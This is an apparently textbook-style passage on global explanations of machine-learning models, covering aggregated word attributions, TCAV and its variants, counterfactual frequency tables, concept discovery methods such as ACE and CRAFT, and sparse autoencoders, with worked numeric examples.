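With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Mor and colleagues used, a word's score is twice its share of all flags minus its share of all unflagged occurrences. "Refund" has 90 of the 291 flags and 10 of the 9,810 unflagged occurrences, so its score is 0.618 − 0.001, or about 0.62. "The" has 200 flags but nearly all of the unflagged occurrences, so its score drops from 1.37 to 0.38. Some scores can be negative, and Mor and colleagues then smooth them without changing their order.

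The result depends on $\alpha$, which the analyst has to choose. In this example, "refund" comes first only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.62. An analyst who trusted 90% of the flags would again find "the" in first place.

Simpler filters would also have fixed the invented example, because dropping function words and words that occur fewer than five times leaves only "refund". But such filters miss some cases in real data. In a set of tweets about the coronavirus, the square-root rule put "corona" among the top 20 words for positive tweets, while the correction moved it to around 750th place. Filters can also remove too much. For toy reviews that the model classified as genuine rather than spam, the top two words under the correction were "not" and "but", and both disappeared when Mor and colleagues left out function words.

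The calculation was very slow at first because Anchor had to test every word of every document. The published version took almost two days for 10,000 documents. Mor and colleagues optimised the code, but it still took more than an hour. They then made it up to 30 times faster, which cut the time from hours to minutes. Their program skips words that could not reach the top of the list even if Anchor flagged all their remaining occurrences. It also picks each replacement word from 50 candidates instead of 500 and requires less certainty about each flag. The faster versions generally found about 80% of the same top words.

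### Which ranking is best

To compare the rules, van der Linden and colleagues introduced a removal test. From each document, they delete the word that ranks highest in the global list, then the two highest, and so on up to $K$ words, and record how far the probability of the original prediction falls:

$$\text{score}(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\text{average over documents of } \left[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

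Here $x^{(k)}$ is the document without its $k$ highest-ranked words. If a single document's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.5, the score for $K = 2$ is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.23. A better ranking makes the probability drop earlier, which raises the score.

The test covered a sentiment classifier for 3,000 short review sentences and a classifier for about 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes. The square-root rule did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few words deleted. The average rule was slightly ahead of the others on sentiment, and the rule that accounts for the spread over classes was the best on the newsgroups.

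Mor and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On tweets and Amazon reviews of at most 200 characters, the average rule did worst, while the square-root rule scored about as well as their correction. However, they changed the test by deleting only the 20 words at the top of the overall list, which left documents without any of these words untouched. Twenty words that occur once each can affect at most 20 documents out of thousands, so the average rule was bound to do badly. In the original test, every document loses its own highest-ranked words, so a bias towards rare words matters much less. The two studies also used different local methods, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the test.

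For a reader who will see only a short list, the version of the test that deletes a short list seems more relevant. But it doesn't distinguish the square-root rule from the correction, although their lists look quite different. For the genuine toy reviews, the square-root list included "the", "to", "this" and "was", while the correction's list included "would", "waste", "only" and "price". The average rule produced "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". Deleting "the" and "to" from a review leaves broken English, which may itself lower the model's confidence and make the square-root rule look more faithful than it is. The correction's list is clearly easier to read, but that doesn't show that it is more faithful.

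Mor and colleagues also tried adding words instead of deleting them. They appended the sentence "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" to all the spam reviews of toys, and accuracy dropped by 32%. It dropped by 2% when they replaced "disappointed" with "unsatisfied". They wrote the sentences by hand and report only eight pairs, but the difference is large in every pair. The model had evidently learned to respond to particular words, and the list included some of them.

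The list doesn't show the context in which the words were used. "Hand" came first for positive coronavirus tweets, which is hard to understand without knowing that people were writing about hand sanitiser. "Thought" pointed to genuine toy reviews because customers used it mostly to express disappointment with a product. A list that begins with "not" shows that the model relies on negation but doesn't show what the customers were negating. Mor and colleagues scored only single words and left phrases to later work because the number of candidates grows quickly.

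### Models that write text

All the rules so far need a single number as the output, but a generative language model produces text, and may produce different text each time it receives the same prompt. We therefore can't measure how important a word is until we decide which aspect of the output to measure. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns the output text into a number, and compares several scalarizers.

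*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) applies counterfactual explanations to properties of a language model's output that a second model can detect. The analyst picks a property, such as negative sentiment, and a classifier that scores it. The language model answers the same prompt many times, the classifier scores every answer, and the analyst combines the scores into one number and sets a threshold. An explanation is a smallest set of words in the prompt whose removal moves the number across the threshold.

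In their introductory example, Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The sentiment of the stories varied widely but was negative on average. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, so the word explains the negative average, but many of the stories were still negative. If the analyst had instead required that very negative stories be rare, there would have been a different explanation or none. Toxic language may appear in only a few per cent of outputs, and an average would hide it, so Goethals and colleagues measure the share of toxic answers over 100 runs.

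Goethals and colleagues tested a more realistic case, political leaning. They gave news headlines to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B, which continued each headline into a news story, and they used another model to label every story left, centre or right. They then took headlines that led to right-leaning stories in most runs, replaced words with underscores, and generated ten new stories for each change. Unlike deletion, underscores show the model that some text is hidden. The masked words counted as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten stories leaned right. Most explanations were a single word, and the average length was 1.12 words for Llama and 1.04 for OLMo.

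Ten runs is a small sample. If a headline leads to a right-leaning story 60% of the time, ten runs will give four or fewer such stories about 17% of the time even when the masked word has no influence. In a twelve-word headline, about two words would be counted as explanations by chance. For a headline that leads to a right-leaning story 80% of the time, the risk per word is below 1%. The explanation also describes the language model and the labelling model together, so a word may matter only because the labelling model mislabels the stories it leads to.

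These are local explanations, each for one prompt. A global version would repeat the procedure over many prompts and combine the results, which brings back the problem of common and rare words. It would also take a lot of computation. For 1,000 twelve-word headlines, ten runs to test each word and ten more for each original headline would mean generating 130,000 stories.

### Grouping words into topics

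One response to scattered synonyms is to score groups of words. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) did this for a neural network that sorted 22,200 consumer complaints about financial products into ten classes with 84.5% accuracy. It first computed an attribution for every word in every complaint. It then grouped the words into 500 topics by clustering their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, which tend to be similar for words with similar uses. A topic's score in a complaint is the highest attribution of any of its words there.

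With topics as columns, "good" and "excellent" can share a column, and the table has far fewer empty cells, so patterns across documents are easier to find. Chan and colleagues' program then groups similar complaints and similar topics, which reduced the table to 28 groups of complaints and 23 groups of topics. In their demonstration, an analyst looks at complaints about customer loans and finds that words such as "auto", "bmw" and "ford" contribute strongly to correct predictions. More than 120 loan complaints contained vehicle words, and the model classified 93% of them correctly. In a plain word list, each car make might have ranked too low for the analyst to notice.

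Grouping also discards information. Taking the highest score gives a complaint with one vehicle word scoring 0.4 the same topic score as a complaint with three such words. Words with similar uses can also affect the model differently. "Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" would probably end up in the same topic, although swapping one for the other reduced the loss of accuracy in the toy reviews from 32% to 2%. Embeddings can even put opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because people use them in similar sentences, and a topic that contains both would be hard to interpret.

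Grouping words into topics doesn't restore their context, because each word belongs to one cluster wherever it occurs. The word "refund" contributes to the same topic whether the customer received one or is still waiting for one. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst needs features that depend on the whole sentence.

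## Explaining a model with concepts chosen in advance

One way to get such features is to choose concepts in advance. A concept is a property that people can name and that many examples share, such as stripes or complaints about service. An analyst who suspects that a model reacts to customers waiting for refunds can collect a few dozen reviews that describe this in different words, some without "refund", and measure how the model responds to what they have in common. If the examples vary enough, the concept keeps its meaning when the wording changes or when an object appears in a different part of a photograph.

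This approach suits an analyst who already has specific concepts to test, such as a suspected shortcut (a watermark, for example) or an expert vocabulary (the signs doctors look for in a scan). But the result can only include concepts on the analyst's list. Someone who tested the invented horse classifier only for riders, hurdles and grass would not learn about the watermark, and could not tell from the scores that the list was incomplete.

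### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones, and the concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped side. The examples need not come from the training data, and the method does not change the network.

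The next step measures whether moving in this direction raises the zebra score. For a photograph $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the directional derivative is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a zebra score. The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast that score rises with each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with gradient (2, −1) has a derivative of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. With gradient (1, −2), the derivative is −1.0 and the same step lowers it.

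The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive derivative. Like ALE, TCAV takes only small steps, so it stays close to real data. A step along a concept direction changes many activations together, unlike a small step in one pixel.

Any set of images produces a direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. A concept can pass without being important. If the scores vary by 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass easily.

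Some results were expected, such as red for fire engines. Others pointed to biases in the training data, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron". Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4, using the signs doctors look for. For grade 1, the model had a fairly high score for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted could compare these scores with her own judgment only because the concepts were ones doctors use. She said she would want the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

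The same procedure works on text, using a language model's activations instead of an image classifier's. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models, includes this form of TCAV, but only for global explanations.

### The caption experiment

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the object.

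All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and the TCAV score was higher for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, the more random the captions had been in training, the better a network recognised the object without them, and the higher its score for the object was. The scores therefore matched the networks' behaviour, though in only four networks and two classes.

Fifty people then looked at saliency maps for two of these networks and judged how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This result counts against saliency maps, but the comparison with TCAV is somewhat uneven because nobody tested how well people interpret TCAV scores.

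### Signs and sizes

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose that among 100 photographs a concept has a derivative of +0.01 in 80 and −1 in the other 20. The score is 0.8, which suggests that the concept supports the class. But the derivatives add up to 0.8 − 20 = −19.2, so on balance the concept counts strongly against the class.

Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivatives instead. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) does this by adding up the derivatives over all images, which would give −19.2 here. A sum, like an average, can hide subgroups, so it is safer to plot all the derivatives as well.

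A derivative also measures only the effect of a tiny change in the activations. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect over a longer path. It sets all the activations at one layer to zero, raises them to their real values in 300 steps and, for each activation, adds up the changes it causes in the class score. It then weights these contributions by how strongly the activations respond to the concept and by where in the image the concept appears. Averaging the result over, say, 200 images gives a global score.

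De Santis and colleagues tested this with a variant of the caption experiment. They gave each class a tag, its own letter in a coloured square, and trained five networks with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong tags. Networks trained with more tags made more mistakes. In all four networks trained with tags, TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags, although the influence of objects and tags clearly differed. The new measure followed the accuracy much more closely.

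The network trained entirely on tagged images ignored the zebra tag and classified any image without a cab or cucumber tag as a zebra. The new measure correctly gave the zebra tag a score near zero, but the list of concepts did not include the absence of the other two tags, which the network had learned to use instead.

Visual-TCAV measures the size of contributions but keeps only those that support the class. In the example with 80 small positive and 20 large negative derivatives, it would leave out the negative evidence, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

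### Counterfactual frequency tables

Concept directions require access to the network's activations, but the counterfactual frequency tables that Hinns and Martens propose require only its predictions. A segmentation model divides each photograph into regions and labels them, for example as "rock" or "person". The analyst then edits one region at a time, has the network classify the photograph again, and counts how often editing a region with each label changes the predicted class. Deliberately changing an input to see how the output changes is called an intervention.

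Hinns and Martens trained a network to recognise six actions from photographs in which the setting indicated the action. All the climbing photographs in the training set showed natural rock, while those in the test set showed other settings such as indoor walls. The network classified 99.43% of the training images correctly but only 21.41% of the test images. When they blurred the regions of the climbing photographs one at a time, rock accounted for 46.2% of all changes in the predicted class, followed by trees with 11.7%. An analyst with only the training images could therefore have discovered the problem.

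In a second experiment, they added the shortcut themselves by putting watermarks on 10% of the horse photographs, or 5% of all training images, and then training a network to distinguish horses from zebras. Removing the watermark changed the predicted class in 1.2% of all images. Six other labels had higher rates, including trees (5.3%) and grass (4.6%). Among the images in which the segmentation model detected a watermark, removing it changed the predicted class in 24.5%, the highest such rate of any label.

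These percentages have different denominators and answer different questions:

| Percentage of | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all class changes found | Which label accounts for most of the changes? | Rock: 46.2% |
| all images | How many predictions in the dataset depend on this label? | Watermark: 1.2% |
| images with this label | How often does the prediction depend on the label when it is present? | Watermark: 24.5% |

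The two watermark figures are consistent, since 1.2% divided by 24.5% is about 4.9%, close to the 5% of images that carried a watermark. The lower figure is needed to estimate how much a shortcut affects the whole dataset, and the higher one to find rare shortcuts that common labels such as grass would otherwise obscure.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In photographs of rowing boats, Hinns and Martens replaced the water with grass. Replacing the sea changed the class more often than replacing rivers (71.5% of the time, against 68.8%), but rivers accounted for 55.1% of the class changes and the sea for 44.9%, probably because rivers were more common in the photographs.

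### How the edit affects the result

Even with the most suitable denominator, the watermark barely stood out. Banners changed the class in 23.8% of the images that contained them, rock in 21.7% and sand in 21.2%. These figures are also hard to compare with the watermark's, because Hinns and Martens inpainted the watermarks (a generative model filled the gap with something plausible) but blurred the other regions.

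Blurring hardly changes snow or still water but destroys the texture of fur, and a blurred watermark may remain recognisable. Blurring a large rock face also removes far more of the picture than inpainting a small watermark. Recolouring is a more specific test. For the handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, changing the background to the next digit's colour made the network predict a different digit, which shows that the colour itself mattered.

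Inpainting can remove an object more completely, but it puts new content in its place. If water becomes grass, the class may change because the water is gone or because grass suggests another class. In one boat photograph, the generative model also altered the faces of the people on board and wrote text across the grass. Hinns and Martens did not try several edits on the same regions, so nobody knows how much the percentages would change with a different edit. As with the fill colour in LIME, the table is worth repeating with at least one other edit.

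The watermark appeared in the table only because Hinns and Martens had specifically looked for it. Their general segmentation model had 133 labels, and "watermark" was not one of them, so they added a second model and prompted it with that word.

### Tables of saliency by segment

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid editing altogether. They compute a saliency map for each image and average it within each labelled region:

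$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y) \in M} A_{x,y}$$

Here $M$ is the set of pixels in the region and $A_{x,y}$ is the saliency of one pixel. The method takes the absolute value of this average, ranks the regions within each image and combines the ranks over the dataset. Grouping saliency by label instead of position solves the problem that made plain averages of saliency maps useless.

Every image contributes to a segment table, whereas a counterfactual table omits images in which no edit changes the class. If a watermark raises the probability of "horse" from 0.60 to 0.99, removing it leaves the class unchanged, so the counterfactual table does not record the watermark's effect. The segment table also takes less computation, because the network doesn't have to classify a new image for every region.

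Hinns and Martens tested the segment table's sensitivity by putting watermarks in random corners of a growing share of zebra training photographs. The table clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra photographs had one. An ordinary accuracy test would have raised concern much later, because accuracy on clean and watermarked test images still differed by only 3.6 percentage points when 25% of the zebra photographs had a watermark. The gap eventually grew to 50 points.

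High saliency is weaker evidence than a changed prediction, and any errors in the saliency maps carry over to the table. Averaging per pixel also favours small regions. A watermark of 100 pixels with an average saliency of 0.9 ranks above a horse of 10,000 pixels with an average of 0.1, although the horse's total is 1,000 and the watermark's is 90. It would be sensible to use the segment table to find candidates and then test them by editing the images.

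### Vocabularies proposed by a language model

A language model can help write the list. For their segment tables, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve regions likely to indicate each class and edited its suggestions. This saves work, but a language model asked what identifies a zebra will probably suggest stripes and a mane, not a watermark. Hinns and Martens added "watermark" to the list themselves in the watermark experiment.

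A much longer list makes omissions less likely, and *Visual concept ranking* can test tens of thousands of concepts. But if 10,000 irrelevant concepts each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, about 500 will pass, so a long list needs a much stricter test.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's responses to guide the language model. The search starts with a vague description such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of the class under investigation. One language model suggests how to change the description based on this probability and earlier attempts, and another rewrites it. The cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. During the search, the program takes the important words from successful descriptions, generates an image for each, and keeps the five words whose images receive the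 highest probability. The analyst needs neither the classifier's activations nor any photographs.

The search can uncover cues that nobody thought to list. For ResNet-50, it found that water, waves and marine animals often triggered the class "snorkel". A vision transformer predicted "space bar" for typing scenes whether or not the key was visible.

Carnemolla and colleagues also studied a benchmark in which the background gives away whether a bird is a landbird or a waterbird. They started from "a picture of a bird" and had another model describe the generated images that the classifier was most confident about. The descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. They used these words to find training photographs with unusual backgrounds and retrained the classifier. The words had evidently identified the right problem, because accuracy on the worst-performing group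 was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% for a method that knew the true groups.

Their main measure of quality, which compares the five words with the name of the class, is less convincing. Random words score 0.03, while UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the vision transformer. But a method that merely repeated the class name would score very well, and one that correctly reported a shortcut would score worse. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a bias in the classifier.

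The image generator adds another uncertainty, because it draws more than the description mentions. A picture of marine animals usually contains water, so the search may attribute the water's effect to the animals. The search also works less well for textures that are hard to put into words, as happened with howler monkeys, which often appear against dense foliage in ImageNet. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes just over four hours per class.

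### Dependence on the probe dataset

A probe dataset is the set of examples on which an analyst runs an explanation method, and it need not be the model's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They fitted a regression to predict the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

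Ramaswamy and colleagues then built concept activation vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are at right angles. Yet linear classifiers could recognise the concepts fairly well in both datasets. The researchers suspect that the similarity is low because the datasets differ. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers did not compare the resulting TCAV scores, which can be similar even when the vectors point in different directions. Still, such a low similarity makes it hard to claim that both vectors represent the same concept.

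The choice of counterexamples also matters. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tried to build directions for signs of melanoma by contrasting images that show them with random images. The classifiers separated the two sets with only 50 to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the team also used images in which experts had marked the sign as absent.

A partial remedy is to replace the linear classifier with a subtraction. De Santis and colleagues and *ConEx* (2026) subtract the average activations of the counterexamples from those of the examples, which gives more stable directions, according to earlier work. But if one dataset shows dogs in parks and the other shows them on sofas, the averages will differ as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but admit that few datasets have concept labels.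 Someone who tests a handful of concepts can collect suitable examples, since Kim and colleagues needed only 30 photographs per concept in one experiment, but testing hundreds of concepts usually means relying on existing datasets.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether models use the listed concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the model recognises toilets and infers the bathroom from them, which is implausible if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Median precision was 37.5% for the scene classes and only 7.6% for the concepts. "Bathroom" reached 43.3%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

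The comparison is slightly biased against the concepts, because the network was trained on the scene classes, whereas each concept was predicted by only a linear classifier on fixed activations. A model may also respond to part of a concept, such as a toilet's white porcelain, without reliably recognising the whole object. Still, the gap is large, and the proposed rule of using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class is a reasonable precaution. Another option is to build the concepts into the model, as in concept bottleneck models, which predict the concepts first and then use them to predict the class.

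### Entangled concept directions

A direction can represent more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, for which they knew the correct rule. One class was "striped triangles", so only stripes and triangles should matter. When all colours were equally common for all shapes, only these two concepts had consistently high TCAV scores. When triangles were the only red shapes in the training data, "red" also had a high score.

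The network did not need red for this task. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the high score came from the overlap between the directions for "red" and "triangle". However, perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a slight influence of red, which would be enough for a high score because TCAV counts only the sign of each influence, not its size.

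Correlated concepts cause the same problem as correlated columns in tabular data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes how a concept's score absorbs the contributions of concepts correlated with it, and proposes measuring the concepts jointly. Nicolson and colleagues recommend a simpler check, computing the cosine similarity between all pairs of concept directions before interpreting any score. If "red" and "triangle" point in nearly the same direction, their scores can't be separated. Kim and colleagues address the problem by training the classifier on related concepts, for example stripes against dots and mesh instead of random photographs. The result then describes the effect of stripes relative to those other patterns.

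Directions can also encode position. If every striped example has its stripes on the left, the direction may mean "stripes on the left", which brings back part of the correspondence problem. Nicolson and colleagues used this property to show that a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left treated left-hand and right-hand stripes differently. Left-hand stripes had high scores, while right-hand stripes often scored no differently from random directions.

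The result can also depend on which layer is tested. In one of the networks Nicolson and colleagues studied, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next. In 5.5% of the cases with artificial shapes and 2.1% of those with ImageNet photographs, the concept counted in favour of the class at half the layers and against it at the other half. Such even splits are rare, but an analyst who tests a single layer can't notice them, so the researchers advise testing several.

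They don't consider any of this a reason to abandon the method. For a suspected shortcut, the analyst can usually check the result directly. If "red" has a high score for striped triangles, the analyst can recolour the triangles and see whether the predictions change.

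## Finding the features a model has learned

Analysts can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Without a list of concepts, they can look for patterns that recur in the model's activations across many examples, then work out what each one responds to. Researchers call such a pattern a learned feature. Like a concept activation vector, it is usually a direction in the space of activations, but finding it doesn't require collecting examples of it first.

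Single neurons, the obvious candidates for features, are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Each neuron supplies one number in a layer's activations, and an analyst can investigate what it responds to by looking at the texts or photographs that activate it most. The same neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, in which case its average effect on the output would not describe its effect for any of the three.

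*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret. A language model can represent many more concepts than a layer has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it can work because any one sentence contains only a few of the concepts. An analyst who wants interpretable units therefore has to find these directions.

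### Clustering pieces of images

ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, looks for recurring pieces in the photographs of one class:

1. Cut every photograph into segments of similar colour and texture, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 segments per image).
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, run it through the network and record the activations at one layer.
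3. Cluster the segments whose activations are close together, and discard segments that fit no cluster well.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster, with its segments as the examples of the concept.

ACE compares activations instead of positions, so it can group a wheel on the left of one photograph with a wheel on the right of another. This largely avoids the correspondence problem that affected SpRAy.

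Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, using 50 photographs for each of 100 classes. For police vans, the lettering "Police" was important and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They then found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training photographs they checked, so jerseys were a useful cue for the class.

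People recognised the clusters easily. About 30 participants tried to pick the odd one out of six images, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. The network's predictions also depended on the clusters. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important ones from test images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the class, so it could mostly classify them without the segments' usual arrangement.

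Discarding outliers keeps the clusters tidy but can also discard a shortcut. Ghorbani and colleagues want the method to drop, for example, grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. It would also drop a watermark that appears in only one of 50 horse photographs, but if ten of them had the watermark, it would supply at least ten segments, which is probably enough for a cluster.

### Splitting activations into parts

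ACE also puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a piece of striped sofa counts either as stripes or as sofa. And since segments have irregular shapes, ACE has to fill the space around them, which can cause missingness bias. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems.

They start from the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, because the aim is to explain the model and not the labels. They take rectangular crops, which need no filling and which resemble the crops that most image networks see in training. They record the activations of every crop at one layer and write them into a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. Then they look for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, that approximately reproduce it:

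$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every direction in one crop. A crop might be 0.7 of one direction plus 0.2 of another. Since the directions can only add to each other, a reader can treat a crop as a mixture of things present in it. The method needs non-negative activations, which many networks produce.

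For the class "chain saw", this gave six parts that seem to show the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The jeans are a useful warning that the features a model learns for a class may not be part of the object itself.

Sometimes a part is hard to interpret because its crops show several different things. Fel and colleagues think this happens because late layers merge whatever belongs to the same class. To fix this, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of the part and repeat the factorisation on their activations at an earlier layer. They showed 73 volunteers a crop with the original group and the new subgroup, and asked which of the two the crop fitted better. About three quarters of the answers favoured the subgroup. The subgroups helped less in a separate odd-one-out test, where experts improved only from 70% to 75%, which may be chance.

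To estimate each part's importance, CRAFT turns the parts down by random amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score each one causes. People given CRAFT's global concepts predicted a model's output on new images better than people given ACE's on all three tasks tested, but on one task both groups did worse than people given no explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders

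CRAFT usually describes one class with a handful of parts, while a sparse autoencoder can look for thousands of features across all classes or texts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the model, that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a candidate for a feature the model has learned.

The encoder turns the activations $x$ into unit values $z$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

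$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ and $c$ are constants learned in training. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one unit. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and $S(z)$ grows with the number or the size of the active units. Without some limit of this kind, an autoencoder with more units than activations could simply copy its input and would have no need to find recurring patterns. Many recent versions drop the penalty and use a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest unit values for each input and sets the rest to zero.

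In an invented example, a layer has three neurons and its autoencoder has four units, with $k = 2$. The constants are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each unit's value is the dot product of its direction and the activations. For the sentence "I am still waiting for my refund", the activations are (1.54, 1.28, 1.00).

| Unit | Direction | Encoder output | After the top-2 rule |
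|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refunds) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 (waiting) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 (cooking) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.42 | 0 |
| 4 (sport) | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 1 × (0, 0, 1), which gives (1.6, 1.2, 1.0). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, so two units describe the sentence almost completely. The second neuron is polysemantic. It has the value 1.2 if refunds are present with strength 2, and also if cooking is present with strength 1.5, so the two cases can be distinguished from the unit values but not from this neuron's value.

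*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders as versions of one problem, which is to approximate the activations by adding up directions from a dictionary. ACE allows one direction per segment, CRAFT allows any non-negative mixture of a few, and a sparse autoencoder allows at most $k$ out of thousands. The autoencoder's main practical advantage is that, like other neural networks, it learns from one small batch of data at a time. Fel, Lubana and colleagues could therefore train on activations from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, for more than 250 million image patches, going through them 50 times.

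One dictionary of 16,000 units for DINOv2 includes a unit that responds to the shadows of dogs, another that responds to barbers but not to their customers, and a third that responds to the edges of petals. The researchers suspect that the model uses shadows to judge depth. A dictionary can reveal features, such as dog shadows, that hardly anyone would have thought to test for. But these examples are hand-picked and don't show how easy the typical unit is to interpret.

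Jørgensen and Hansen studied a language model, Gemma 2 9B, using existing autoencoders of about 131,000 units, about ten of which are active at a time. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, looked for units whose activity predicted the tags users had given their posts, and kept only the best matches. To test whether these units influence the model, they fixed one unit at a high value while the model answered unrelated instructions. In the example above, fixing the cooking unit at 5 would change the activations to (1.54, 5.28, −2.00). Another language model then rated whether the tag's topic appeared in the answers. The ratings were close to those for answers the model gave when a prompt told it to include the topic. This is fairly strong evidence that some units affect what the model writes, which their correlation with the tags could not show on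 its own.

### Choosing the settings

All of these methods leave several decisions to the analyst, including which layer to examine. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a late layer for ACE because late layers are better at grouping objects, while early ones are better at grouping colours and textures. An analyst who chooses too early a layer gets a long list of colours and edges, but if the layer is too late, the examples for one unit may share nothing except their class.

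The number of units is harder to choose because an autoencoder with more units can seem better when it is actually worse. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 units on the activations that bird photographs produce in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They measured how much better the units matched human-annotated properties than the units of an untrained autoencoder did. They also edited photographs to change only one property, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching units switched on or off.

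With the top-k rule, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 units, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many units in the larger dictionaries apparently correlated with a property without representing it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the best size depends on the data and the type of autoencoder. On more varied photographs, some types kept improving up to 1,024 or 2,048 units.

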